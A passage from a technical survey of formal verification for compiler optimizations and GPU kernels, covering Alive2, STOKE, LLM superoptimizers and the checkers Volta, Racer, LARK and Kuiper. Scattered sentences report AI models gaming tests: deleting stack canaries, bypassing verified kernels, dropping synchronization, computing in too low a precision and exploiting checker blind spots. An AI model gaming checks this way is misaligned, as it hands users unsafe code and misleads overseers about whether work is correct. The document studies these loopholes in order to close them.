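The proofs exposed differences that random tests would rarely find. GPT-5.6 Terra's softmax kernel used a maximum function that ignores NaN, while the reference passes NaN on. This kind of fault was the most common in the twelve-gate audit. Opus 5 wrote a kernel that returned −0 where the reference returns +0. Requiring exact equality rules out both kernels, although the −0 is harmless in most programs.

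It also rules out some optimizations, because the order of additions is part of the specification. A kernel that splits a sum among threads would generally fail, even if its answer were more accurate. Browne and colleagues were not trying to write fast kernels. Their proofs cover the sequential translation, so they apply to the CUDA code only if the translator is correct and the kernel has no data races. For kernels that reorder additions for speed, neither method proves an error bound that holds for every input.

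## Proving optimized CPU code and compiler passes correct

Rounding makes exact equality a hard standard for GPU kernels to meet. Integer code on ordinary processors doesn't have this problem, because reordering integer additions never changes the final bits. Compiler researchers have worked for decades on proving that such code stays correct after optimization, and some of their tools now check code that language models write.

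One approach, used for the C compiler CompCert, is to prove the compiler itself correct once, so that the proof covers every program it compiles. The other is translation validation, which checks each output of a compiler against its input. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman introduced it in 1998, and Necula applied it to an optimizing compiler in 2000. If a check fails, the developer can keep the unoptimized code.

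Proving an existing compiler correct is much harder than designing one to be proved correct. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a full proof of LLVM, which then had about 2.6 million lines of C++, as impractical. *Translation Validation of Bounded Exhaustive Test Cases* (Lopes and Regehr) explains that recovering the high-level algorithms from such code is too difficult. Translation validation avoids this problem because the checker never examines the optimizer, so it works equally well when the optimizer is a language model.

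### Refinement

Optimized code has to refine the original, which means that for every input it does only what the original allowed. The two don't have to be equivalent, because C leaves some operations undefined, such as division by zero, and a compiler may then choose any behavior.

*Alive2 Part 1*, by Lopes and Regehr, gives an example with two functions. The first returns x / y. The second returns 8888 if y is 0, and x / y otherwise. A compiler may replace the first with the second, because the first allows any result when y is 0. It may not do the reverse, because the result when y is 0 would no longer be defined.

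LLVM optimizes programs in its own intermediate code, which has two main kinds of undefined behavior. Division by zero is immediate, so anything may happen from then on. Other operations, such as an addition that overflows when the compiler has assumed it won't, produce a meaningless value called poison, which spreads through later arithmetic. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define refinement case by case:

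| What the original does | What the optimized code may do |
|---|---|
| Triggers immediate undefined behavior | Anything |
| Returns poison | Return any value or poison, but not trigger immediate undefined behavior |
| Returns an ordinary value | Only return the same value |

A peephole optimization replaces a few related instructions with fewer or faster ones. One such rewrite turns `x + 1 > x` into `true`. This is always right for ordinary whole numbers, but a signed 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to that number on a typical processor gives −2,147,483,648. The comparison is false in that case, so the rewrite is wrong for one input out of about 4.3 billion.

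C makes the rewrite valid by leaving signed overflow undefined. In LLVM's code, the label `nsw` ("no signed wrap") records this:

```llvm
%a = add nsw i32 %x, 1
%r = icmp sgt i32 %a, %x
```

For the one problematic input, `%a` and `%r` are now both poison, so the optimized code may return anything, including `true`. Without `nsw`, the same rewrite is a bug. AlphaDev's sorting shortcut was likewise correct only if two of the numbers were already in order.

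*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports that GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler replaced this comparison with `true`, yet computed the largest integer plus 1 as the smallest integer. These results contradict each other, but C permits both.

### How a solver searches for a counterexample

An SMT solver is a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. To check a rewrite, a validator gives the solver the conditions under which the rewrite would fail. For the example above, they are:

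$$\exists x:\ (x + 1 \text{ does not overflow}) \wedge \neg(x + 1 > x)$$

The solver can treat `x` as 32 unknown bits and turn the addition and the comparison into true-or-false formulas about those bits. It then rules out large groups of values at once. No value of `x` meets both conditions, so the rewrite is correct for every input.

If the addition has no `nsw` label, the first condition disappears, and the solver finds the counterexample x = 2,147,483,647. A test with five random inputs would have about one chance in 860 million of finding it.

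### Alive2 and its limits

Alive2 automatically checks LLVM's optimizations by comparing a function's code before and after. It tries to prove that the optimized version refines the original, or to find an input for which it does not. Lopes and colleagues ran it on LLVM's own unit tests and reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which developers had fixed by the time of the 2021 paper.

LLVM had been passing those tests, but Lopes and Regehr explain that many of them check very little. For example, a test of an optimization that replaces division with a bit shift might only check that the output contains a shift instruction. Alive2 compares what the code computes before and after optimization, for all inputs.

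Some of the bugs arose because developers disagreed about what LLVM's intermediate code means. The manual was vague about what `select`, an instruction that picks one of two values, should do with poison. At least five rules were possible, and different parts of the compiler followed different ones, so LLVM compiled some real programs incorrectly. The researchers had to help the developers agree on a rule before anyone could say which optimizations were correct, and they contributed eight corrections to the manual.

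Alive2 also has several limits:

- **Loops:** It checks only a fixed number of iterations, so it can miss a bug that appears in a later one. An early version checked just one.
- **Function calls:** It checks one function at a time and can't validate optimizations that span several.
- **Time:** Floating-point arithmetic, wide divisions and complicated memory accesses can take the solver too long.
- **Number sizes:** A proof for 32-bit integers says nothing about 64-bit ones.
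- **Machine code:** It stops at LLVM's intermediate code. Berger, Briles and colleagues, in *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend*, extend validation to the step that produces code for 64-bit Arm processors.

Language models can help overcome some of these limits by writing proofs in Lean, which can cover integers of every size and any number of loop iterations. Liao and colleagues built Trivet, which states the refinement claim in Lean, splits it into cases and proves the routine ones without a model. A language model then writes proofs for the remaining cases, while a parallel process uses the model to search for a counterexample.

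Trivet proved all 74 valid rewrites in the researchers' test set correct and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. Alive2 had timed out on ten of the valid rewrites. All the loops came from a restricted class, so the result doesn't extend to loops in general.

A model could prove an easier claim than the one it was given, so Trivet rejects any proof that changes the claim, relies on a nonstandard axiom or contains `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A reviewer still has to trust the formal description of LLVM's code, but doesn't have to read the model's proof. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026) applies refinement proofs to code translated from C to Rust.

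### STOKE's random search

Alive2 checks a rewrite that someone has already proposed, while a superoptimizer has to find one. STOKE, which *Stochastic Superoptimization* (2012) introduced, does this by making random changes to assembly code, such as swapping two instructions. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) gives the cost that it tries to reduce, where T is the original program and R is the rewrite:

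$$\text{cost}(R, T) = w_e \cdot \text{eq}(R, T) + w_p \cdot \text{perf}(R)$$

The first term measures how much the two programs' outputs differ, and the second estimates the running time of the rewrite. The weights set how much each term matters. STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the weighted sum, and it accepts one that raises the sum by Δ with probability e^(−βΔ), where β is a setting.

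Suppose β and both weights are 1, and a correct program has an estimated time of 10, so its cost is 10. A random change cuts the time to 6 but makes 5 output bits wrong, for a cost of 11. STOKE accepts this change about 37% of the time. If a later change repairs the 5 bits without adding time, the program is correct again and costs 6. Passing through incorrect programs lets the search reach fast, correct ones that would be hard to reach through correct programs alone.

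Proofs are slow, so STOKE first runs each candidate on a few test inputs, which eliminates most of the wrong ones. A symbolic validator then tries to prove that a promising candidate matches the original code on every input. The search follows no plan that a reader could reconstruct, so the proof can't rely on one.

This method has mostly worked on very short programs. *SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier superoptimization datasets as containing programs with 2 to 15 instructions and no loops.

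### Language models as superoptimizers

Wei and colleagues used language models to rewrite longer assembly programs, which averaged 130 lines and included loops. The models started from code that the GCC compiler had produced at its highest standard optimization level. The researchers trained a small model, SuperCoder, by reinforcement learning, and the reward for a program that passed all its tests was its measured speedup.

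SuperCoder's code passed the tests for 95.0% of 200 programs and was on average 1.46 times as fast as GCC's. Claude Opus 4, which produced the fastest code of the models not trained for this task, passed 51.5% with an average speedup of 1.43. Both averages count a program that failed or ran slower than GCC's as a speedup of 1, because a user could keep GCC's version. These models are much less capable than those of late 2026.

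The researchers proved none of the programs correct, because existing equivalence checkers for assembly could not handle such complicated control flow. Their tests ran 96.2% of the lines in the programs, but some of Claude Opus 4's programs passed even though it had removed stack canaries. A canary is a value that the compiler places in memory to detect a buffer overflow before an attacker can exploit it. Removing it saves a few instructions and makes no difference on normal inputs.

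An equivalence proof could accept this change too, unless its specification required the canary. A security engineer reading the assembly would have a good chance of noticing that the check was gone.

*LLM-Vectorizer* (2024) shows how much a proof can add to tests. Its language model rewrote loops so that one instruction handles several numbers at once. The researchers tested the results by comparing checksums, then gave them to Alive2. These are the results for 149 loops, with the middle two rows worked out from the published totals:

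| Result | Loops |
|---|---|
| Failed the test | 24 |
| Passed the test, but Alive2 showed it was wrong | 37 |
| Passed the test, and Alive2 could not decide | 31 |
| Passed the test, and Alive2 proved it correct for a limited number of iterations | 57 |

Of the loops that passed the test, about 30% were wrong, and Alive2 proved fewer than half correct. *LLM VeriOpt* (2026) uses verification during training as well, which could prevent a model from earning rewards for code that only passes weak tests.

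### New rules for LLVM

Language models can also suggest rules for the compiler itself. *LPO* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took more than 800,000 short instruction sequences from real programs that LLVM had already optimized. A language model proposes a better version of a sequence, and LLVM's optimizer checks the proposal's syntax and tidies it up. A filter then discards proposals that are unlikely to help, and Alive2 checks the rest. If Alive2 finds a counterexample, the model gets one more attempt.

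One of the rewrites simplifies this calculation on whole numbers that are never negative:

$$\max(2 \cdot \max(x, 1), 16) = \max(2x, 16)$$

The inner maximum only matters when x is 0, and the outer one then gives 16 either way, so the inner one is redundant. Two existing superoptimizers, Souper and Minotaur, missed this.

The researchers reported 62 missed optimizations to LLVM. Its developers confirmed 28, fixed another 13, and declined three, one of which would have blocked other, more valuable optimizations. Alive2 can prove that a rule is correct, but it can't determine whether the rule is worth adding.

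None of the fixes the researchers timed significantly sped up SPEC CPU2017, a standard set of programs. All the differences were within 2%, where noise can have a large effect. This may be due more to LLVM's maturity than to the rules, since a year of LLVM development also made no significant difference on the same programs.

LLVM's maintainers still generalized the rules and wrote them into the compiler by hand, so people read each one before it affected other programs. AI systems are starting to take on both steps. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) uses language models to generalize rules. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) has AI agents add 19 missed optimizations to LLVM and tests whether their code is correct and worthwhile.

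### A language model in place of Triton's compiler

In *AI as a Compiler*, GPT-6 Astra replaces Triton's compiler, translating Triton source into PTX. People can still read and edit the source. The model's kernels ran at 0.83 to 3.34 times the speed of those produced by Triton's compiler.

An ordinary compiler normally produces the same output each time, but a language model may not. In five attempts at the same 8-bit convolution, the model's best kernels were between 1.71 and 2.23 times as fast as Triton's. A one-time proof like CompCert's is therefore not possible, and someone has to check each new kernel.

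The researchers tested whether the model follows the source or relies on familiar patterns. They gave it a kernel named ReLU whose comments asked for GELU, a different function, and a matrix multiplication that subtracted products instead of adding them. In both cases, the model translated what the code actually did.

For each kernel, the researchers ran a tool that looks for unsafe behavior and compared the output with Triton's on random inputs, including some designed to cause overflow or loss of precision. They could also require a proof from Volta, the equivalence checker by Driscoll and colleagues that the next section describes. The original Volta doesn't support many of the newest GPU instructions, so the model had to avoid them to get a proof. These are the best speeds on a B200 in 16-bit precision, relative to Triton:

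| Kernel | With a proof | With tests only |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Matrix-vector multiplication | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Matrix multiplication | 0.24 | 1.03 |
| FlashAttention | 0.78 | 1.37 |
| Convolution | 0.77 | 1.35 |

Requiring a proof did not slow down the two simplest kernels but made matrix multiplication more than four times slower. The researchers then extended Volta to cover more instructions. The extended version verified 16 of the 22 kernels in the study without restricting the model.

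The extension also enlarged the trust boundary, which is everything a proof assumes without proving. The code that a user has to trust grew from 42,000 to 60,000 lines, and the researchers do not claim that the extended checker is sound, so it might accept an incorrect kernel. Even established checkers can have bugs, such as the one Xu and colleagues found in Alive2 while searching for new LLVM rules.

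The kernel with the 3.34× speedup was not among the 16 and has passed tests but has not been proved correct. Part of its speed comes from building the numbers +1 and −1 by setting their sign bits directly. Volta treats numbers as exact mathematical values and can't analyze their bits, which is probably why it could not verify this kernel.

### Csmith and CompCert

The best evidence of what a compiler proof achieves comes from Csmith, a program that Yang and colleagues wrote to find compiler bugs. It generates random C programs that avoid undefined behavior, so each has only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code for some valid program.

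CompCert was no exception, but its errors were in parts that the proof did not cover. It compiled this function to return 0:

```c
int bar(unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1. This bug and five like it were in the unproved front end, which translates C into the input for the proved part. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover more of this translation.

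The formal description of the PowerPC processor caused another problem. It omitted the size limit on a number stored inside an instruction, so CompCert could generate an instruction that does not exist. The assembler, which turns assembly into machine code, rejected it.

Yang and colleagues found optimizer errors in every compiler they tested except CompCert. By early 2011, they had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler in which they could no longer find wrong output using Csmith. Csmith did not generate floating-point code at the time, so this result covers only part of C.

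Later tests did find problems in CompCert. In a reply to *Trust, But Verify*, a post on Regehr's blog, someone from the CompCert project describes missing cases in versions 2.0 and 2.1, after the developers added 64-bit integers. In those cases the compiler stopped with an internal error. The proof guarantees that any code CompCert produces is correct, but not that CompCert will always produce code.

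## Proving an optimized GPU kernel equal to its reference

Checkers such as Alive2 compare programs that run on one thread. A GPU kernel spreads its work over thousands of threads, and an optimized kernel often divides that work differently from its reference. It also adds numbers in a different order, so rounding usually makes the two results differ in some bits. Several recent tools avoid this problem by treating every number as an exact real number. The order of additions then doesn't matter, and any remaining difference is a logic error.

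### Running a kernel on variables

Symbolic execution runs a program on variables instead of numbers, so each output becomes a formula. In an example from Vu and Tan, one program computes `t = x + y` and returns `t * t`, while another returns `x*x + 2*x*y + y*y`. A computer algebra system can expand the first formula, (x + y)², subtract the second and get zero, so the two programs agree for every x and y. Symbolic equivalence checking makes this comparison for each output of a kernel and its reference.

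Online softmax, which FlashAttention uses in place of the textbook version, is a more realistic case. In this code from Driscoll and colleagues, slightly shortened, `m` is the running maximum and `d` is the running sum:

```cuda
float m = -INFINITY, d = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < N; i++) {
  float new_m = fmaxf(m, x[i]);
  d = d * expf(m - new_m) + expf(x[i] - new_m);
  m = new_m;
}
y[tid] = expf(x[tid] - m) / d;
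```

For two inputs, a and b, the textbook version gives this first output:

$$y_0 = \frac{e^a}{e^a + e^b}$$

The online version reaches its first output in three steps:

1. After the first round, `m` is a. The old sum was 0, so `d` is e^(a−a), which is 1.
2. After the second round, `m` is the larger of a and b. Call it M. The old sum shrinks by a factor of e^(a−M), so `d` is e^(a−M) + e^(b−M).
3. The last line divides e^(a−M) by `d`:

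$$y_0 = \frac{e^{a-M}}{e^{a-M} + e^{b-M}}$$

Multiplying the top and bottom by e^M turns this into the textbook formula. M cancels, so it doesn't matter which input is larger. A checker can get the same result mechanically by cross-multiplying the two fractions and subtracting:

$$e^a\left(e^{a-M} + e^{b-M}\right) - e^{a-M}\left(e^a + e^b\right) = e^{2a-M} + e^{a+b-M} - e^{2a-M} - e^{a+b-M} = 0$$

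### Volta

Driscoll and colleagues' tool, Volta, applies this method to the PTX code of two kernels. The number of threads and the sizes of the data must be fixed, and every branch and memory address must depend only on these and the thread's index, not on the input values. Each loop then becomes a fixed list of instructions. Volta stops with an error if a kernel breaks these rules.

Many machine learning kernels follow these rules. For example, attention restricted to earlier tokens branches on a token's position, not its value. A kernel that finds the k largest numbers breaks the rules because it places each number by comparing it with others.

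A GPU could interleave the steps of 128 threads in an enormous number of ways, but Volta tries only one. It runs each thread in turn until that thread reaches a barrier, and records every memory location the thread reads or writes. If two threads access the same location without synchronizing in between, and at least one of them writes to it, Volta reports a data race.

If a kernel has no races, checking one order of the threads' steps is enough, because every order gives the same result. Between barriers, any two neighboring steps by different threads either use different locations or only read, so swapping them changes nothing, and repeated swaps can turn any order into any other. Driscoll and colleagues checked the central part of this argument in Agda, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

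Volta then has to decide whether the formulas are equal. For formulas made of sums, products and exponentials, it relies on a theorem about expressions of this form, where each p and h is a polynomial in the inputs:

$$p_1 e^{h_1} + p_2 e^{h_2} + \dots + p_m e^{h_m}$$

If the exponents are all different (ignoring constants, which can move into the p's), the expression is zero for every input only when every p is zero. Roughly, this is because one exponential eventually outgrows the rest, so they can't cancel it. Volta can therefore collect the terms with the same exponent and check that each coefficient is zero. In the softmax example, e^(2a−M) and e^(a+b−M) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so their coefficients are zero.

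The theorem doesn't cover maximums, so Volta simplifies the few patterns in which these kernels use them, such as the maximum M in softmax. Volta doesn't support square roots, which many normalization kernels need.

Driscoll and colleagues tested Volta on kernels written by people, AI systems and a compiler:

| Kernels | Written by | Result | Time per kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven versions of a sum, from an NVIDIA tutorial | People | Four equivalent, three rejected for races | Under 0.01 seconds |
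| Seven matrix multiplications from Boehm's tutorial | People | All equivalent | About 2 minutes |
| Three versions of FlashAttention | People | All equivalent | Under 3 minutes |
| One convolution | AI | Equivalent | 46 seconds |
| Three matrix multiplications | AI (Claude Code) | All equivalent | Under 1 minute |
| Three matrix multiplications | TileLang's compiler | All equivalent | 4 to 79 seconds |

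Boehm's later kernels are hard to check by reading. The AI-written convolution went through 13 rounds of optimization and ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch. Its PTX has 1,312 lines, compared with 463 for the plain reference.

The specialized decision method mattered most for attention. Z3, a widely used general solver, could handle the formulas from the sums, matrix multiplications and convolution. It failed on all three FlashAttention kernels, even when the researchers gave it the rule that eˣ times eʸ is eˣ⁺ʸ.

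Volta compares only the first thread block of each kernel and assumes that the others behave the same way, so a kernel that did its work in the first block and skipped it in all the others could pass. An honest programmer is unlikely to write such a kernel, but an AI system might, since AI systems have found stranger loopholes in tests. Volta also can't check optimizations that change how work is divided among blocks, and it doesn't support the asynchronous copies that many recent kernels use.

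### Racer

Vu and Tan designed Racer, which they presented in October 2026, to find bugs in kernels that people already use. Racer executes every thread block and can follow a computation through several kernels in a row. It also supports asynchronous copies and some atomic operations, which let many threads update one number without losing updates.

One of its examples is a known bug in vLLM. Many models encode a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers. Some pair neighbors, so that x₀ goes with x₁. Others pair the first half of the list with the second, so that in a list of four, x₀ goes with x₂. vLLM used the second method for a model that needed the first. If c and s are the cosine and sine of the angle, the first output of each version is:

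| Version | First output |
|---|---|
| Correct | c·x₀ − s·x₁ |
| vLLM's | c·x₀ − s·x₂ |

The difference is s·(x₁ − x₂), which equals 1 when s and x₁ are 1 and x₂ is 0, so Racer reports that the kernels differ and gives these values as a counterexample.

Racer first uses an algebra program to check whether each pair of formulas is equal. If the program can't tell, Racer tries specific numbers, using exact fractions where it can, and then uses Z3 to search for an input that gives different results. If none of these steps gives an answer, Racer reports "unknown".

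Racer reuses a proof when two outputs have the same formulas apart from variable names, because proving thousands of outputs separately would take too long. For one kernel with 2,048 outputs, 16 proofs were enough, and the total time fell from 205 seconds to 17.

### Bugs in 2,408 production kernels

Vu and Tan ran Racer on 2,408 kernels from 41 open-source projects. They found 82 bugs in 23 libraries, including 25 bugs in FlagGems. Of the 82 bugs, 76 were previously unreported. Maintainers had fixed 29 of these and acknowledged four by the time of the paper, and independent contributors had validated another eight.

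They use the bugs to identify four blind spots of differential testing:

- **Rare values (7 bugs):** The function hardshrink replaces every number from −0.5 to 0.5 with zero. A kernel in the library attorch leaves 0.5 itself unchanged. Random inputs almost never include exactly 0.5.
- **Hidden inputs (11 bugs):** A kernel in Triton-distributed adds partial sums to an output cell without first setting the cell to zero. New memory often happens to contain zeros during a test, but in production it may hold an old result. Racer treats the old contents as one more unknown.
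- **Unchecked outputs (6 bugs):** A kernel in flash-linear-attention writes 4,096 results even when the output has room for only 64. Those 64 are correct, so a test that looks only at the output passes. The other 4,032 overwrite whatever comes next in memory.
- **Errors below the tolerance (6 bugs):** The InstanceNorm kernel that adds a small constant instead of subtracting it is one of these.

The other 52 bugs, including vLLM's, don't fit these groups. An ordinary comparison with an independent reference, run with the right settings, would have been enough to expose 40 of them, almost half of all 82 bugs. The existing tests skipped the faulty path, contained the same faulty logic or left out the comparison.

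Vu and Tan also looked at how many of the 82 bugs other methods would find:

| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Comparing outputs on every possible input | 47 |
| compute-sanitizer, NVIDIA's tool for detecting memory errors and races | 18 |
| Volta | 9 |

These numbers favor Racer because the set contains only bugs found with it, so the comparison can reveal what the other methods miss but not what Racer misses. The count of 47 also rests on a judgment about each bug, since nobody could run every possible input. It assumes that the tester already has a correct reference and the settings that trigger the bug. Volta scored low mostly because it couldn't run the kernels, and in 41 cases it stopped at an unsupported instruction.

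Racer found 76 of the 82 bugs automatically. The researchers found the other six by reading the code and formulas of kernels whose verdict was "unknown".

The verifier could not execute 499 of the kernels (20.7%). Some used integer operations or forms of synchronization that it doesn't support, and others chose addresses or branches based on the data. For 1,698 kernels (70.5%), it proved equivalence for at least one configuration and found no sign of a bug in the other configurations. It found a possible bug in another 197 and ran out of time on 14.

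The quality of the references also limits these proofs. Some references came from independent libraries, but an AI agent drafted others under the researchers' direction. In some comparisons, the reference was the same kernel with different settings, so a mistake that affects both settings equally would go unnoticed.

### LARK

Volta and Racer both compare a kernel with another kernel, which must itself be correct. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the kernel with a PyTorch program and has AI agents write the proof in Lean. Browne and colleagues also use AI agents and Lean, but they require the same 32-bit result. *LARK* uses exact arithmetic, so it allows a kernel to reorder its sums.

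LARK first needs a Lean model of the GPU's memory, threads and barriers, with a definition of each instruction. The researchers tested every definition against a real GPU on random inputs and found that one used eˣ where the hardware computes 2ˣ.

LARK then handles each kernel in four steps:

1. A fixed program translates the kernel into Lean and prints it back as text. The text must match the original exactly.
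2. Lean checks a proof that the threads don't race.
3. An AI agent groups the instructions into larger segments, such as the body of a loop, and proves that the grouped version behaves like the original.
4. An agent proves that the grouped version computes the same function as the PyTorch program.

If an agent makes a mistake in its grouping or its proof, Lean rejects the proof. To trust the result, people don't have to read the kernel or the proofs, but they do need to review the model of the GPU, the description of the kernel's inputs and launch settings, and the Lean version of the PyTorch program. An AI agent also writes the Lean version, which the researchers test against PyTorch but don't prove correct.

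The researchers tried this on kernels for 12 single operations and five combinations of operations, including attention. Every model had to verify the same kernels. These are the results for kernels in PTX:

| Model | Single operations proved (of 12) | Combinations proved (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | Not tested |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7 | Not tested |
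| GLM 5.3 | 10 | 1 |
| Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 5 |

The failures were proofs the models couldn't finish, not faults in the kernels. On the single operations in PTX and CUDA, GLM 5.3 cost about $73 per proved kernel, including failed attempts. That is a lot to spend on each candidate in a search that may try hundreds, but a developer could run the proof only on the kernel the search selects.

The researchers also made 42 faulty kernels, each by changing one thing in a verified kernel, such as an address or a loop limit. LARK rejected all of them. Lean should never accept a proof of a false statement, so this mainly tests whether the GPU model and the statement being proved are right.

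They then tested LARK on ten production kernels from vLLM and four other open-source projects. LARK verified nine and rejected the tenth because of a data race, although the race did not affect the output. The researchers had rewritten parts of each kernel to fit LARK, and in nine of the ten at least one change affected the meaning of the code, such as treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. At least eight of the nine proofs are therefore about code that differs slightly from what the projects ship.

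LARK also models a GPU with unlimited memory, so the theorem does not cover anything a kernel writes outside its output. The theorem would not rule out a bug like the one in flash-linear-attention, where 4,032 extra results overwrite other data.

### Kuiper

A developer can also have the AI system write the kernel in a language that requires proofs from the start. In a PLDI conference workshop paper, *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, Martínez and Sorensen (2026) did this with Kuiper, a GPU language designed for verification. A Kuiper kernel includes a statement of what it computes. For a matrix multiplication, the statement is essentially that `c` ends up holding the product of `a` and `b`. A verifier checks the code against the statement, and a compiler then turns the code into CUDA.

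The researchers found that KernelBench's updated test still accepted a softmax kernel that left half of its output unwritten. The test also rejected a textbook matrix-vector multiplication kernel because its output differed from PyTorch's by as much as 53.5. The kernel added about a million products from left to right, while PyTorch added them in a different order. When the researchers added a standard correction for rounding error, the largest difference fell to about 0.03.

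Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 produced Kuiper kernels for all 100 problems in KernelBench's first level. They first wrote a kernel and ran the benchmark's tests, because testing takes much less effort than proving. They then added the statement to be proved and its proof, using the verifier's error messages to correct them.

For simple operations such as ReLU, the proof guarantees the exact floating-point result. The paper's text lists 14 such problems, but its table lists 22. For the other problems, the proof guarantees only that the output approximates the right real number, with no limit on the error. The textbook kernel that was off by 53.5 meets the same guarantee as its corrected version.

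Even with the proofs, the agents needed human oversight. Early in the project, they repeatedly submitted programs that called PyTorch or bypassed the verified kernel. The researchers banned this and reviewed every solution, partly to make sure that the statement it proved was strong enough. They also asked for changes to make the code more readable. The proofs still rely on a few technical facts that have not been proved.

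Much of the code is short because the agents built a library of verified parts. The kernel for mean squared error, for instance, squares the differences with one part, adds up the squares with another, and divides the sum by the number of differences. After writing this kernel, the agents wrote three other error measures in about 60 lines each.

### Rounding, sizes and speed

Two programs that are equal in exact arithmetic can still differ in ways that matter in practice. If both inputs to the two-number softmax are 100, the textbook version computes e¹⁰⁰, about 2.7 × 10⁴³. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the result overflows to infinity, and infinity divided by infinity is NaN. The online version subtracts 100 first and returns the correct 0.5. The proof that the two are equal would therefore also let a developer replace the safe version with the unsafe one.

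The same weakness would let some cheating through. Volta treats a conversion between number formats as if it changed nothing, so it would accept a kernel that calculates in too low a precision, the most common violation on SOL-ExecBench. Developers still need numerical tests to catch this, and LARK's reports include the result of one, with its tolerance, beside the theorem.

A proof from Volta, Racer or LARK also applies only to the sizes checked. Checking a smaller version to save time is risky, because a proof for any other shape would have missed the shortcut in GPT-5.5's fake ReLU kernel. The benchmark's shape is probably far too large for Racer, which executes every thread. With Kuiper, one proof can cover all sizes that meet the stated conditions.

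None of these proofs shows that a kernel is fast. Martínez and Sorensen write that their kernels can't yet compete with hand-tuned CUDA. The kernels that LARK verified did better, and in PTX they beat the fastest available library on 11 of the 14 tasks that had one. But the tasks were small. The matrix multiplication took about 3 microseconds, so the result may not hold for the large multiplications that dominate in real models. On a batch of 32 multiplications, cuBLAS was 1.3 times as fast as the verified kernel. cuBLAS used asynchronous instructions that Zhang and colleagues have not yet modeled, so LARK would have rejected a kernel that used them.

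## Data races and memory errors in GPU kernels

Volta, Racer and LARK can follow the threads in a single order only because they also check for data races. Between one barrier and the next, let W be the set of memory locations that a thread writes and R the set that it reads. The kernel has no data race if, for every two different threads i and j:

$$W_i \cap (W_j \cup R_j) = \varnothing$$

The main memory error is an out-of-bounds access, a read or write outside the intended array. Tests often miss both data races and out-of-bounds accesses because the output can still be right. Readers miss them because the code looks normal or because the mistake is a missing line.

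### A missing barrier

Zhang and colleagues give an example from an AI-written PTX kernel of about 300 lines that multiplies two matrices of 16-bit numbers. A single warp computes each tile of the result in 16 rounds:

1. The threads copy the next pieces of both matrices into shared memory.
2. They wait at a barrier.
3. They load the pieces from shared memory and multiply them on the tensor cores.
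4. They wait at a second barrier, then start the next round.

If the AI system leaves out the second barrier, a fast thread can overwrite a number that a slower one has yet to load. On a particular GPU, the whole warp may finish loading before any thread starts the next copy, so the kernel passes every test. PTX doesn't guarantee that order, and another GPU could behave differently. To find the error by reading the code, someone would have to notice that one line is missing among hundreds that look alike.

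LARK finds the data race by comparing memory addresses, so detection doesn't depend on timing. Its proof of race freedom fails and produces a counterexample with two threads and the memory location where their accesses conflict, which shows where the barrier belongs.

Checkers can differ in what they treat as synchronization. In this kernel, the threads of a warp also execute each tensor core instruction together. In Volta, Driscoll and colleagues treat such an instruction as a barrier for the warp, while in LARK, Zhang and colleagues assume that it doesn't order memory accesses. Volta might therefore accept this kernel even though LARK rejects it.

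Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2025), in *ProofWright*, list the removal of necessary synchronization among common examples of reward hacking.

### NVIDIA's reduction tutorial

A kernel that is correct on an older GPU can have data races on a newer one, even if nobody edits it. A well-known NVIDIA tutorial by Mark Harris presents seven versions of a kernel that adds up a list of numbers, each faster than the one before. The last three rely on the threads of a warp moving in lockstep, as they did on older GPUs, where every instruction acted as a barrier for the warp.

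A similar kernel, which Liew, Cogumbreiro and Lange, in *Sound and Partially-Complete Static Analysis of Data-Races in GPU Programs*, use as an example, contains this step (with shorter names):

```cuda
if (tid < 32)
  s[tid] = sum = sum + s[tid + 16];
```

Thread 0 reads `s[16]`, and thread 16 writes to it. If all 32 threads run in lockstep, they all read before any of them writes, so thread 0 gets the old value. Otherwise, thread 16 may add `s[32]` to `s[16]` before thread 0 reads it. Thread 0 then gets the changed value, and the total can be wrong.

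Starting with its Volta GPUs (unrelated to the Volta checker), NVIDIA no longer guarantees that threads in a warp run in lockstep. *Towards an Accurate GPU Data Race Detector* (Nayak, Ghosh and Basu, 2026) explains that the change was meant to prevent deadlocks in programs with fine-grained locks, where threads of the same warp could wait for each other forever. NVIDIA also added `__syncwarp()`, a barrier for a single warp, which programmers now have to insert themselves.

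Driscoll and colleagues' checker proves the tutorial's first four versions equivalent and rejects the last three for data races. A reader who learned GPU programming from the tutorial might well approve all seven versions.

### An out-of-bounds read that returns zeros

Driscoll and colleagues found a memory error of this kind while verifying an AI-written convolution. In outline, 64 threads read from an array of 48 numbers:

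```cuda
__shared__ int A[48];
int v = A[tid];
if (tid < 48) {
  // use v
}
```

Threads 48 to 63 read past the end of the array but never use the values. On the Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs tested, these reads returned zeros and the program kept running. NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer can also miss them. Volta reported the error because it has the size of the array and the address that each thread reads.

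The fix is to move the read inside the `if`. Both versions behave identically on current GPUs, so comparing their outputs can't distinguish them, but the unfixed version isn't guaranteed to work on future GPUs.

### Tools that watch the kernel run

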